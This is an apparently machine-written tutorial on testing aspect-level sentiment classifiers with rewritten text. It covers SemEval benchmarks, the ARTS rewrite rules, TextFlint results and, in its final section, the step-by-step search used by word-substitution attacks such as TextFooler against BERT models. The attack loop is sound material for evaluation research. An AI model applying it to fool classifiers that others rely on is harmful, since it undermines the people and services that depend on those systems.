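# Adversarial robustness of aspect-level sentiment classifiers: building, running and reading tests that rewrite the text

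## What aspect-level sentiment classifiers do, and which rewrites test them

Sentiment analysis automatically sorts texts by the opinion they express, usually into positive, negative and neutral. Early systems assigned one label to a whole text, but reviews often hold several opinions. A customer may praise a laptop's speed and complain about its price in the same sentence. An aspect-level sentiment classifier takes a text and the name of one thing in it, called an aspect, and returns the sentiment toward that aspect alone. An aspect can be a dish, a waiter, a battery or a price.

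An aspect-level sentiment classifier can score well on a standard test while making little use of the aspect it is given. To check for this, researchers rewrite the test sentences in ways that still let them know the correct answer, and count how often the classifier gives it. A classifier is adversarially robust if its answers stay correct when someone deliberately changes the text to expose its errors.

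### One sentence, two tasks

*SemEval-2014 Task 4* (Pontiki, Papageorgiou and colleagues, 2014) gives the example "I hated their fajitas, but their salads were great." A sentence-level classifier must return one sentiment for the whole sentence. Positive would be wrong about the fajitas, negative would be wrong about the salads, and neutral would be wrong about both. An aspect-level classifier receives the sentence once with "fajitas" and once with "salads", and should return negative for the fajitas and positive for the salads. The aspect given with the sentence is the target aspect, and any other aspect in the sentence is a non-target aspect.

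A sentence-level classifier computes g(S) from a sentence S, while an aspect-level classifier computes M(S, a) from S and an aspect a. Both return one of the three labels. The aspect is usually a word or phrase in the sentence, which Pontiki and colleagues call an aspect term. They also define a version of the task in which the aspects are broad categories, such as food and price. A sentence can express an opinion on a category without naming it, as "Delicious but expensive" does for both food and price.

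### How BERT receives the aspect

By 2020 the most accurate aspect-level classifiers used BERT, a language model from Google. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) pretrained it on 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia, using two tasks. In the first, the procedure picks 15% of the word pieces at random and hides most of them, and the model predicts the original pieces from the words on both sides. In the second, the model receives two stretches of text and predicts whether one followed the other in the source. The second task prepares BERT to take a pair of texts as one input, such as a sentence and its aspect.

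BERT takes the pair as a single sequence: a classification token, the sentence, a separator token, the aspect and another separator token. Song, Wang and colleagues (2019) used this order in *Attentional Encoder Network for Targeted Sentiment Classification*. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) put the aspect before the sentence in *BERT Post-Training for Review Reading Comprehension and Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis*. BERT also adds a learned vector to each token to mark which of the two texts it belongs to. For the fajitas review, the aspect text is just the word "fajitas". Each token can draw on all the others, so BERT can connect "fajitas" in the aspect text with "hated" in the sentence.

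The network's output at the classification token is a vector h, 768 numbers long in the smaller version of BERT, that represents the whole input. One added layer turns it into three probabilities:

p = softmax(W h + b)

Here W is a 3 by 768 matrix of weights, b holds three biases, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest probability. Fine-tuning trains this layer's 2,307 parameters together with BERT's, which number about 110 million, on labelled reviews. *Adversarial Training for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with BERT* (Karimi, Rossi and Prati, 2020) explains that a sentence with several aspects appears in the training data once for each aspect, each time with that aspect's label.

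Sun, Huang and Qiu (2019), in *Utilizing BERT for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis via Constructing Auxiliary Sentence*, found that the pair format was more accurate than a plainer design in which BERT receives the sentence alone and a separate classifier handles each aspect. For the pair format, they wrote the aspect out as a second text, such as a question about the safety of a location. On SentiHood, a collection of comments about urban neighbourhoods, sentiment accuracy rose from 85.5% to between 92.1% and 93.6%, depending on the wording of the second text. On restaurant reviews, with three labels, it rose from 86.9% to between 88.7% and 89.9%.

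Xu and colleagues added a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They point out that a model that has learned mainly from Wikipedia may fill the gap in "The ___ is bright" with "sun", where a laptop reviewer would have written "screen". So they continued BERT's pretraining tasks on reviews and also trained it on a large set of questions and answers. The resulting model, BERT-PT, was the best of those that later researchers evaluated in the first large robustness test of this task.

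None of this forces a classifier to use the aspect. Training reduces error on the labels, and when a sentence has the same label for every aspect, the classifier can reach zero error on it from the sentence alone. How often sentences are labelled this way depends on the dataset.

### The benchmark data

Most research on the task uses the laptop and restaurant reviews that Pontiki and colleagues prepared for SemEval 2014, a competition in which teams ran their systems on shared data. In *Tasty Burgers, Soggy Fries*, Xing, Jin and colleagues (2020) surveyed 63 deep-learning papers on aspect-level sentiment from leading conferences between 2015 and 2020 and found that 50 used these reviews.

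The competition's organisers gathered 3,845 sentences from laptop reviews and 3,841 from restaurant reviews, and held back 800 of each for testing. Annotators marked every explicit aspect term and gave it one of four labels: positive, negative, neutral, or "conflict" for an aspect that the sentence both praises and criticises. The test sentences contain 654 aspect terms for laptops and 1,134 for restaurants. Later researchers drop the conflict cases (16 for laptops and 14 for restaurants), which leaves the usual test sets of 638 and 1,120 items. An item is a sentence together with one aspect, so a sentence can supply several items or none.

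Most of the labels are positive. Of the 1,120 restaurant items, 728 are positive, so a program that always answered "positive" would score 65%, and on laptops it would score 53%. Some labels are also debatable. The annotators could not tell whether "12.44 seconds boot time" was praise, complaint or a plain fact, because they saw the sentence without the rest of the review.

Most SemEval sentences have one aspect, or several with the same sentiment. To address this weakness, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2019) built MAMS (Multi-Aspect Multi-Sentiment) from New York restaurant reviews, as described in *A Challenge Dataset and Effective Models for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*. Three researchers marked the aspects and their sentiments by hand and deleted every sentence that did not contain at least two aspects with different sentiments. This left 13,854 items with aspect terms, 1,336 of them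 for testing, with an average of 2.62 aspects per sentence.

### Why ordinary accuracy says little

Xing and colleagues found that in 83.9% of SemEval laptop test items and 79.6% of restaurant items, no other aspect has a different sentiment from the target aspect. These shares include sentences with only one aspect. A classifier that ignores the aspect can still be right on all these items. If it classified them all correctly, it would score at least 83.9% on laptops, compared with 78.53% for the best aspect-level model they tested.

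*Survey of Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis Datasets* (2022), like the dataset's builders, describes the SemEval task as mostly reduced to sentence-level analysis. Jiang and colleagues had measured the effect on scores by training TextCNN, a small convolutional network that never receives the aspect. It got 75.9% of the restaurant items right. Three networks of the same period that do receive the aspect scored 75.6%, 76.2% and 77.2%, so receiving it made little difference to accuracy. On MAMS, the same three scored between 74.6% and 77.6%, while TextCNN dropped to 52.7%.

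A classifier that ignores the aspect must show a fall of that kind on MAMS. It gives one answer per sentence, but the aspects of each sentence have at least two different labels, so at least one answer must be wrong. With an average of 2.62 aspects per sentence, it can get at most 1.62 of every 2.62 right, or about 62%, if the test sentences resemble the rest. BERT with the pair input, trained and tested on MAMS, scored 82.2%, only about two points below its restaurant score. A fine-tuned model can evidently learn to use the aspect when the labels in its training data depend on it.

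Models trained on SemEval data seldom need to distinguish the target's sentiment from that of other aspects in the sentence. Xing and colleagues tested their best model, BERT-PT, on only the items where the target's sentiment differs from that of every other aspect. Its accuracy fell from 78.53% to 59.32% (35 of 59 items) on laptops and from 86.70% to 63.93% (78 of 122) on restaurants.

These subsets are small, so by the usual margin of error the laptop figure could be off by about twelve points either way and the restaurant figure by eight or nine. Neither margin is wide enough to explain the fall, but confusion between aspects may not be the only cause. Sentences with opposed opinions could be longer or more complicated than average, and their targets are probably less often positive, which is the easiest label to guess in data like these. A natural subset cannot separate these causes.

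A larger collection of mixed sentences is not a full answer either. *Multi-Instance Multi-Label Learning Networks for Aspect-Category Sentiment Analysis* (2020) also tested on a subset of restaurant sentences with mixed sentiments, and added MAMS because the subset was so small. But MAMS covers only restaurants and took expert labour to make. Its test set also has a larger share of neutral items (about 45%, compared with 17.5% in the SemEval restaurant set), so a model that does worse on MAMS may simply be bad at recognising neutral mentions.

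Rewriting avoids this problem. The tester takes a sentence that the model already classifies correctly and changes one thing in it. If the model then classifies it incorrectly, the change is probably the reason.

### What counts as an adversarial example

The term "adversarial example" comes from work on neural networks in general. Karimi and colleagues describe adversarial examples as inputs with small changes that cause a network to make mistakes, and mention images in which the change is invisible to the eye but the network's output is completely different. Changes to text are always visible. The definition for text has to rest on what a human reader would answer, because a small edit such as adding "not" can reverse the meaning, while a thorough rephrasing can preserve it.

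Write H(S, a) for the label that a careful reader gives aspect a in sentence S. Take a model M, a sentence S, a target aspect a and its correct label y, and suppose the model starts out right. A rewrite S′ is an adversarial example for M if all of the following hold:

- H(S, a) = y and M(S, a) = y
- H(S′, a) = y
- M(S′, a) ≠ y

The condition H(S′, a) = y is the most important and the hardest to guarantee. If a rewrite inadvertently changes the sentiment expressed toward the target, the model's new answer may be correct but scored as an error. The condition covers only the target, so anything else in the sentence may change.

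How testers search for such an S′ depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, they have the model's internal parameters and can calculate how each part of the input affects the output. Karimi and colleagues use this access in training. They compute g, the gradient of the log-probability of the correct label with respect to the word vectors, and shift those vectors by −ε g/‖g‖, a step of length ε in the direction that lowers the probability fastest. The shifted vectors need not correspond to any sentence, so a reader could not label them and they do not count as a rewrite. With black-box access, testers can only submit texts and see the output, which is a label or perhaps its probability. Customers of a commercial service normally have only black-box access.

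An attack uses either kind of access to search for a rewrite that one model gets wrong, for instance by swapping words and keeping the swaps that make the correct label less probable. A static test set is a collection of rewrites made once and then run on every model. The Aspect Robustness Test Set (ARTS) of Xing and colleagues is static, and fixed rules produced its sentences without using any of the models.

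Scores from a static test set and from an attack mean different things. A static set gives every model the same items, which makes comparison simple, but those items may miss a given model's weak spots. An attack searches for each model's weak spots, so two models under the same attack are tested on different sentences, and one may score higher because the search stopped early. The sentences that fooled one model can be saved and reused as a static set, but they were selected because that model got them wrong, so a fair comparison has to leave that model out.

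### Three kinds of rewrite

A rewrite can change only the wording and leave every opinion in place, change what the sentence says about non-target aspects, or reverse the sentiment toward the target. The table shows examples of each for "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries", with "burgers" as the target. All the sentences come from Xing and colleagues except the meaning-preserving one, which is an illustration that swaps in synonyms. "Conflict" means that the sentence contains both praise and criticism.

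| Kind of rewrite | Sentence | Burgers | Fries | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | Tasty burgers, and crispy fries. | positive | positive | positive |
| Meaning-preserving | Delicious burgers, and crunchy fries. | positive | positive | positive |
| Context-changing, by reversing a non-target aspect | Tasty burgers, but soggy fries. | positive | negative | conflict |
| Context-changing, by adding an aspect | Tasty burgers, crispy fries, but poorest service ever! | positive | positive | conflict |
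| Label-reversing | Terrible burgers, but crispy fries. | negative | positive | conflict |

Only the synonym version means the same as the original. "Tasty burgers, but soggy fries" describes a different meal, so a reader judging it by similarity of meaning would reject it. It is still a fair test of the classifier's answer for burgers, because nothing about the burgers has changed.

The common term "label-preserving" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify which label stays the same. The soggy-fries sentence preserves the label for burgers but reverses the label for fries, so the same rewrite is label-reversing for a tester who asks about the fries. It also changes the label of the whole sentence from positive to conflict, which a classifier with the usual three labels cannot return. The "poorest service ever" sentence is even harder to label as a whole, because some readers would call it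 negative overall. A sentence-level classifier that changes its answer on either sentence has not made a mistake, and a tester who counts the change as an error will wrongly report that the classifier is fragile. Only the meaning-preserving rewrite should leave the answers of both aspect-level and sentence-level classifiers unchanged.

Each kind of rewrite also catches different faults. For example, a classifier that always labels burgers positive passes every meaning-preserving and context-changing test on positive burgers, and only a label-reversing rewrite exposes it. A classifier that ignores the aspect and returns the overall sentiment passes label-reversing tests on single-aspect sentences, because the overall sentiment reverses along with the target's. But on "Tasty burgers, but soggy fries" it gives the same answer for both aspects, so it must be wrong about one. A classifier that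 has only memorised the word "tasty" handles the soggy fries well enough but may fail when a meaning-preserving rewrite changes "tasty" to "delicious".

A label-reversing rewrite needs a different failure condition. The reader gives the target a new label y′, and the model fails if M(S′, a) ≠ y′, often by repeating its original prediction. Such a sentence is not strictly an adversarial example, because the definition requires the label to stay the same. But a model that never changed its prediction would do well on a test made only of label-keeping rewrites.

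### Earlier tests on altered text

Researchers had begun to test classifiers on edited versions of their own test data shortly before this, mostly on other tasks. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) includes experiments on natural language inference, where a model predicts whether one statement, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. A standard dataset for this task has the same flaw as SemEval, because a network given only the hypotheses still got 69% right. Editing the premise so that the correct answer changes removes that shortcut. A model trained on 500,000 unedited pairs scored 90.4% on unedited test pairs and 54.3% on pairs with an edited premise. A model trained on only 8,300 pairs, including edited ones, scored lower on the unedited test pairs (73.5%) but about ten points higher on the edited ones (64.6%).

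*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) describes the practice in general terms. A contrast set C(x) is a sample of the texts x′ within some distance ε of an example x, each with its own correct label y′. It may include texts that keep the label of x as well as texts that change it. A model is consistent on the set if it labels every member correctly. The original burgers sentence and its rewrites form such a set. Xing and colleagues, who place ARTS in the same line of work, likewise give credit only when a model labels a sentence and all its rewrites correctly.

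*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced CheckList, a testing method based on software engineering practice. In an invariance test, the input is changed in a way that should leave the prediction the same. In a directional expectation test, the change should move the prediction in a specified way. For an aspect-level classifier, meaning-preserving and context-changing rewrites serve as invariance tests, and label-reversing rewrites serve as directional ones. The soggy fries rewrite would not be an invariance test for a sentence-level classifier, because it can change the sentiment of the sentence as a whole.

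Unlike the definition above, invariance and directional tests do not require the correct answer. As *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) explains, they compare the output for the original text with the output for the changed one. The invariance condition, for example, is M(S′, a) = M(S, a), which does not include the correct label y. A tester can therefore run these tests on unlabelled reviews. However, a classifier can pass an invariance test by making the same mistake twice, such as calling both the delicious burgers and the tasty burgers negative.

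## Writing a robustness test set by rule

ARTS starts from the usual SemEval 2014 test items. A program rewrites each item using up to three rules, which Xing and colleagues call RevTgt, RevNon and AddDiff. RevTgt reverses the sentiment toward the target aspect, so it is a label-reversing rewrite. RevNon reverses or strengthens the opinions on the other aspects, and AddDiff adds new aspects to the sentence, so both are context-changing rewrites. ARTS contains no meaning-preserving rewrites.

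The program can reverse an opinion only if the words that express it are marked. The SemEval annotators marked aspects and their labels, but not opinion words. Xing and colleagues took those from annotations that Fan and colleagues had made in 2019 for a separate task. In "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries", for example, "tasty" describes the burgers and "crispy" describes the fries. Repeating the whole procedure on other reviews requires the same kind of annotation.

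### Reversing the target's sentiment

RevTgt first looks up the target's opinion word in WordNet, a database of antonyms and other relations between English words. Many words have several senses, so the lookup can return an antonym for the wrong one. To reduce this risk, the program keeps only antonyms that match the word's part of speech in the sentence. It prefers antonyms that occur in the dataset's vocabulary, and picks at random if several remain. For example, "It's light and easy to transport" becomes "It's heavy and difficult to transport".

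The part-of-speech filter is easy to inspect, but it can't distinguish two senses of a word that are the same part of speech. "Light" is an adjective whether its opposite is "heavy" or "dark", and in one sentence the program changed a laptop's weight from "light" to "dark". Xing and colleagues put such wrong antonyms at about 2%. They decided against choosing candidates by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. With GPT-2 as the language model, that method was right on only 38.4% of a random sample, and its choices were harder to interpret.

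Some opinions, especially those expressed in long phrases, have no suitable antonym, so the program adds a negation instead. It puts "not" before the opinion word if that word is an adjective or a verb. Otherwise it negates the nearest verb, so that, for example, "The menu changes seasonally" becomes "The menu does not change seasonally".

Adding "not" works on far more wordings than swapping in an antonym, but no fixed position for "not" suits every sentence. Putting it before the adjective correctly produces "the food is not good", but also turns "it has good food" into "it has not good food". Ungrammatical negations make up roughly another 1.1%. Negation also doesn't always reverse the sentiment. A customer who writes that the menu does not change seasonally may be complaining or only stating a fact, and a tester who expects "negative" would count "neutral" as an error.

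Finally, the program compares the opinions on either side of each conjunction and uses "and" if they have the same sentiment and "but" if they differ. "The food is good, and the decor is nice" becomes "The food is good, but the decor is nasty". This keeps the sentence natural, but it also means the classifier can detect the contrast from the word "but" alone, even if it can't interpret the new opinion word.

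### Changing what surrounds the target

RevNon leaves the target's opinion unchanged and makes the sentiment of every other aspect in the sentence oppose it. If another aspect has the same sentiment as the target, the program reverses that sentiment by the method just described. If the aspect already has the opposite sentiment, the program strengthens it with an adverb such as "very", "really" or "extremely", picked at random from a list collected from the training data.

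The name RevNon is slightly misleading, because some of its rewrites reverse nothing. Agha, Frasincar and colleagues, in *Enhancing the Aspect Robustness Score of the HAABSA++ Model Using Adversarial Training*, give the example "Decor needs to be upgraded but the food is amazing!", where the decor is the target. The sentiment toward the food is already the opposite of the sentiment toward the decor, so the program only changes "amazing" to "greatly amazing". This is a much milder test than turning crispy fries into soggy ones, and the randomly chosen "greatly" does not fit "amazing".

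RevNon also has more requirements than RevTgt. The sentence must have at least one aspect besides the target whose sentiment isn't neutral, and the target must not share its opinion word with another aspect. In "great food and service", for instance, replacing "great" would reverse the sentiment toward both.

AddDiff needs a stock of phrases. To build it, the program finds each opinion word in the dataset and extracts the phrase around it with a constituency parser, which divides a sentence into nested phrases. The restaurant stock includes "staff is friendly and knowledgeable" as a positive phrase and "service is severely slow" as a negative one. For each test item, the program randomly selects one to three phrases that describe aspects the sentence does not mention and that differ in sentiment from the target, then appends them to the sentence. For example, it added complaints about the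 management, the music and the slow service to "Great food and best of all GREAT beer!"

AddDiff leaves the original opinions unchanged, needs no antonym for the target, and works on every item, including those with only one aspect. The tester can make the test harder by adding more phrases, and Xing and colleagues tried up to five. But any parsing mistake ends up in the new sentence. Xing and colleagues' stock contains the phrase "texture is a velvety", and Agha and colleagues print a rewrite in which a complaint about a slow kitchen ends with "but a lot of food and a nice pizza place."

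A new aspect must be absent from the sentence, but it can still overlap in meaning with the target. For example, Agha and colleagues extracted the negative phrase "Lobster ravioli was very salty". If the program appended it to a sentence that praises the food in general, a reader might no longer call the opinion on the food positive. A tester can avoid this by listing which aspects include which others, but each domain needs its own list.

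### One sentence through all three rules

Xing and colleagues illustrate RevNon with the sentence "It has great food and a reasonable price, but the service is poor", where the target is the food. The table also shows what the other two rules would produce, using "terrible" as the antonym of "great" and two phrases from their restaurant examples.

| Rule | Sentence | Food (target) | Price | Service | Added aspects |
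|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | It has great food and a reasonable price, but the service is poor. | positive | positive | negative | none |
| RevTgt | It has terrible food but a reasonable price, but the service is poor. | negative | positive | negative | none |
| RevNon | It has great food but an unreasonable price, and the service is extremely poor. | positive | negative | negative | none |
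| AddDiff | It has great food and a reasonable price, but the service is poor, music is too heavy, and tables are uncomfortably close. | positive | positive | negative | music and tables, both negative |

A robust classifier should change its answer for the food to negative on the RevTgt sentence and keep it positive on the RevNon and AddDiff sentences. A classifier that always returned the majority sentiment would get the food right on the original, where two of the three opinions are positive, and on RevTgt, where two of the three are negative. It would get the food wrong on RevNon and AddDiff, where most of the opinions are negative but the food is still great.

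The RevTgt sentence contains "but" twice because the conjunction rule applies to each pair of neighbouring opinions separately, and the opinions in both pairs differ. It is understandable but clumsy, and a human editor would probably rephrase it.

The same sentence supplies two more items, one with the price as the target and one with the service. When the target is the service, which is negative, RevTgt would make it good and change "but" to "and". RevNon would only strengthen the praise for the food and the price, and AddDiff would append more praise. One sentence with three aspects can therefore give up to nine rewrites.

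### What the rules produced

The rules do not apply equally often. The table gives the number of items from each source.

| | Original items | RevTgt | RevNon | AddDiff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops | 638 | 466 | 135 | 638 | 1,877 |
| Restaurants | 1,120 | 846 | 444 | 1,120 | 3,530 |

The totals of 1,877 and 3,530 include the original items, so ARTS has 1,239 new laptop items and 2,410 new restaurant items. About a third of the set is unmodified SemEval data, and about half of the new items come from AddDiff. Plain accuracy over the whole set therefore mixes original sentences with rewritten ones and gives RevNon little weight, especially for laptops. The score that Xing and colleagues propose partly avoids this by counting an original and all its rewrites as one unit.

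Most of the original targets are positive, so reversing them produces mainly negative ones. The ratio of positive to negative items falls from 2.66 to 1.5 for laptops and from 3.71 to 1.77 for restaurants. The accuracy of a program that always answered "positive" would fall from 53% to 47% for laptops and from 65% to 55% for restaurants. The sentences are also about four words longer on average.

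The rewrites were meant to separate the target's sentiment from that of the other aspects. The share of items in which at least one other aspect has a different sentiment rises from 16% to 59% for laptops and from 20% to 67% for restaurants. The 59% and 67% include the original items, so the share among the new items alone must be higher, at about 81% for laptops and 89% for restaurants. The share in which every other aspect differs in sentiment from the target rises from 9% (59 items) to 38% for laptops and from 11% (122 items) to 42% for restaurants, which gives a tester many more usable items.

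RevTgt is missing for 172 laptop items and 274 restaurant items, about a quarter of each set, because they have no annotated opinion words. Li, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Implicit Sentiment in Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis with Supervised Contrastive Pre-Training*, checked the annotations by hand and found no opinion word for the target in 27.27% of laptop test items and 23.84% of restaurant ones. They give the example "The waiter poured water on my hand and walked away", which is plainly a complaint about the waiter. Adding "not" would remove the complaint without turning it into praise.

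Numbers cause the same difficulty. Readers recognise "a 2-hour wait", an example from Xing and colleagues, as negative because they know how long people usually wait. To reverse it, the program would need the information that ten minutes is a short wait, which neither an antonym dictionary nor a negation provides. Xing and colleagues estimate that 1.4% to 6.6% of items depend on common sense in this way. The larger share of items without opinion words probably also includes neutral mentions, which have no sentiment to reverse.

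Leaving these items out makes the test easier in one respect. When Li and colleagues ran BERT with the aspect as a second text, it got 89.21% of restaurant items right when they had an opinion word and 65.54% when they didn't. For laptops, the scores were 81.47% and 69.54%. RevTgt and RevNon therefore start from sentences that classifiers already handle relatively well, and a good score on them is little evidence that a classifier can handle indirect complaints. Testing those complaints requires writing the rewrites by hand.

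### The human check

Two native speakers judged the items on fluency and sentiment. For fluency, they decided whether the new sentence read as well as its source. For sentiment, they checked whether RevTgt had reversed the target's sentiment, whether RevNon had changed each of the other opinions as intended, and whether AddDiff had left the target's sentiment the same. Xing and colleagues settled disagreements between the judges, who then repaired every rejected item with as small an edit as possible.

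| | Laptops | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted as fluent | 92.27% | 92.35% |
| Agreement between judges on fluency | 91.10% | 92.69% |
| Accepted for sentiment | 93.93% | 95.24% |
| Agreement between judges on sentiment | 94.14% | 95.61% |

These acceptance rates are shares of all 1,877 laptop items and 3,530 restaurant items, including the unmodified originals. If none of the originals failed, the 145 laptop items and 270 restaurant items that failed on fluency are 11.7% and 11.2% of the new ones, and those that failed on sentiment are 9.2% and 7.0%. The published percentages therefore somewhat overstate how reliable the rules are on their own.

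The repairs make this less of a problem for ARTS, but anyone who runs the program on new data without the check will keep the faults. Not every sentiment failure makes the target's label wrong, because in RevNon the failure may affect another aspect. But a test set with several percent of its labels wrong would make a perfect classifier look fragile, and could hide a small difference between two good ones.

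The procedure also chooses antonyms, adverbs and phrases at random, so two runs can produce different sentences. Researchers who want to compare their results should use the released set rather than generate their own. One advantage of fixed rules is that each change has a recorded reason.

### TextFlint

The rules soon became part of a general toolkit, *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which collected 20 transformations that work on many kinds of language task and 60 made for particular tasks. The last group includes RevTgt, RevNon and AddDiff, which are for aspect-level sentiment. A user supplies a data file and a configuration file that names the transformations, and the program writes out the changed texts with their labels. It can also apply several transformations in sequence, for example reversing an opinion and then adding typing errors.

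The general transformations include meaning-preserving rewrites that ARTS lacks, such as replacing a word with a synonym, contracting "will not" to "won't" and inserting typing errors such as "Irland" for "Ireland". Most of these don't require annotated opinion words. Some transformations still need care in this task. A synonym can be weaker or stronger than the original word, and the general list also contains antonym swaps and added negations, which would reverse the sentiment without updating the label.

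Gui and colleagues ran ten models on rewritten SemEval restaurant items. They chose 847 items with obvious opinion words, from which RevTgt produced 847 rewrites, RevNon 582 and AddDiff 847. The table shows accuracy for three of the models and the average of all ten. The original scores are for the 847 chosen items, which are easier than the full test set. TD-LSTM is an older network that reads the text before the aspect separately from the text after it.

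| Model | Original | RevTgt | RevNon | AddDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-LSTM | 86.42% | 22.42% | 79.58% | 81.35% |
| BERT | 90.44% | 37.17% | 52.46% | 55.96% |
| BERT with the aspect added | 90.32% | 62.59% | 57.04% | 81.58% |
| Average of ten models | 86.83% | 31.16% | 67.73% | 66.55% |

TD-LSTM does as well as the aspect-aware BERT on AddDiff but gets fewer than a quarter of the RevTgt items right. AddDiff puts the new phrases at the end of the sentence, often far from the target, so a network that relies mainly on nearby words can score well without capturing much of the sentence's meaning. RevTgt changes the word that determines the sentiment toward the target. A test set with only AddDiff would have ranked the two models as equal.

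The abstract of *TextFlint* reports that BERT's accuracy on this task falls by more than 50%. That figure matches the version of BERT without the aspect added to its input, which falls by 53 points on RevTgt. With the aspect added, BERT falls by 28 points. The larger figure therefore mostly reflects the weakness of a model that lacks the usual aspect input, rather than that of aspect-level classifiers in general.

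The scores are not interchangeable with those on ARTS, even though the rules have the same names. For BERT with the aspect, the results are close on RevTgt (62.59% here and 63.00% on ARTS) and AddDiff (81.58% and 79.20%), but far apart on RevNon (57.04% and 83.33%). The extra RevNon items alone cannot explain this gap, because BERT would still score about 64% if the 582 items included all 444 from ARTS and it got every additional one wrong. The sentences or the trained models must also differ.

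One possible reason is the human check. For each transformation, Gui and colleagues had three raters score 100 pairs of original and changed texts for plausibility and grammar on a scale from 1 to 5. They used the ratings to assess the transformation in general, not to repair individual items. This takes much less work than judging thousands of sentences, and it shows whether a rule usually produces readable English. But they did not ask the raters whether the sentiment labels were right, so the check does not show how many labels are wrong.

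### Later sets made by the same rules

A rule that replaces an opinion word also records where the new word is. *Aspect-specific Context Modeling for Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses this to test a related task, finding the words that express the opinion on a given aspect. In "The food is tasty but the service is very bad!", the answer for the aspect "food" is "tasty". The paper's benchmark, advABSA, combines the existing ARTS items for classification with a new set for extraction.

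The new set has 1,002 laptop sentences with 2,404 aspects and 2,009 restaurant sentences with 5,743 aspects. One source sentence is "Works well, and I am extremely happy to be back to an apple OS." With "works" as the target, RevTgt changes "well" to "badly" and "and" to "but", so the model should now return "badly". AddDiff keeps "well" as the answer and appends complaints about games and video chat. One of these, "but games being the main issue", fits poorly because it was cut from another sentence.

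Ma and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the opinion words exactly. They report F1, which combines the share of returned answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the model finds. F1 on laptops fell from 69.74% on the original test set to 38.76% on the rewritten one when the input did not mark the aspect, and from 83.83% to 73.69% when it had a marker before and after the aspect. Classification can reveal a fault, and extraction can help locate it. A model that extracts "badly" but still outputs "positive" has misclassified the word, while one that extracts "happy" has used the opinion about the wrong aspect.

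Agha and colleagues extended the classification test to restaurant reviews from the next two SemEval competitions. They kept only aspects named in the sentence and removed repeated annotations of the same aspect. The 2015 test set grew from 559 to 1,725 items and the 2016 set from 623 to 1,868, again including the originals. RevTgt applied to 442 and 454 items, but RevNon to only 165 and 168, because most sentences in these reviews have a single aspect.

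They describe no human check of the new sentences, so the error rates the judges found in ARTS are the best available guide to the quality of these sets. They also call the need for annotated opinion words a major drawback, since most datasets lack them. The same drawback would apply in other languages, where a tester would also need a dictionary of antonyms and a suitable parser. TextFlint works with Chinese as well as English, but Gui and colleagues report aspect-level scores only for English reviews.

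Newer work tries to rely less on fixed word lists. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) defines a valid edit as one that reverses the target's sentiment, preserves the sentiment toward every other aspect and changes as little as possible. This is stricter than the ARTS check on RevTgt, which asked judges only about the target. Under the 2026 definition, changing "great" to "terrible" in "great food and service" is invalid when food is the target, because it also reverses the sentiment toward the service.

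The same paper lists a fault for each of several ways of making such edits. Word substitution can sound unnatural. A masked language model, which fills a gap in a sentence as BERT does in pretraining, may choose a word that makes the label wrong. Editing a graph of the sentence's meaning and turning it back into text can introduce grammatical errors or change the meaning elsewhere in the sentence. Fixed rules make the intended label easy to predict, but a language model can use the whole sentence to choose a word that fits.

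## Searching for edits that change a model's prediction

An attack uses a model's predictions to choose each edit, unlike the rules behind ARTS. It needs no annotated opinion words, and it can find model errors on wordings that no rule covers. Most attacks are designed to preserve the text's meaning.

A search can mislead because it accepts any edit that changes the model's answer, and the quickest way to change a good model's answer is to change the sentiment. Attacks include filters against this, but researchers built the best-known attacks for classifiers that judge a whole text, so their filters don't specifically protect the aspect.

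### The common loop

Most attacks that work by changing words follow the same steps:

1. Rank the words of the sentence by their influence on the model's prediction.
2. Take the most influential word and propose replacements for it.
3. Discard replacements that break the grammar or move the meaning too far.
4. Submit each remaining version to the model.
5. Stop if the model gets a version wrong. Otherwise keep the replacement that most lowers the probability of the correct label, and go on to the next word.

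TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, is a simple example. It has black-box access and receives the model's probabilities. To rank the words, it deletes each one in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label Y falls. For a word w in a text X, the score is

I(w) = P(Y | X) − P(Y | X without w)

If deleting a word changes the predicted label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability to that word's score. Ranking words by the effect of deleting them is called leave-one-out ranking. The attack then skips stop words (very common words such as "the" and "when") because replacing them tends to ruin the grammar.

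TextFooler finds replacement words by comparing word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent how words are used. It takes up to 50 words whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the original word's vector, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Ordinary word vectors often place opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together, so TextFooler uses a set made for finding synonyms. It keeps only candidates with the same part of speech as the original word. The Universal Sentence Encoder then turns the original and edited texts into vectors, and TextFooler drops any candidate that changes the text's vector too much. If several candidates change the prediction, it chooses the one that keeps the text most similar to the original.

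Against BERT, this search took an average of 166 queries for movie-review sentences of about 20 words, and 1,134 for whole reviews of about 215 words. A tester can easily run that many on a local model, but a paid service may charge for each query or limit the number allowed. The ranking makes the search efficient. When Jin and colleagues chose words at random and changed the same share of them, BERT still got 68.3% of the movie sentences right, compared with 11.5% when they used the ranking.

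A synonym list offers the same substitutes for a word in every sentence, so a substitute may not fit the context. One of TextFooler's outputs replaces "shows" with "testify" in a sentence about a man showing ransom money to another man. Two attacks from 2020 try to avoid this by taking candidates from BERT's masked-word prediction. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Aspect based Sentiment Classification* (Mamta and Ekbal, 2022) describes both. BERT-Attack, by Linyang Li and colleagues, replaces words with BERT's suggestions. BAE, by Garg and Ramakrishnan, does the same and also inserts new words. Both use leave-one-out ranking.

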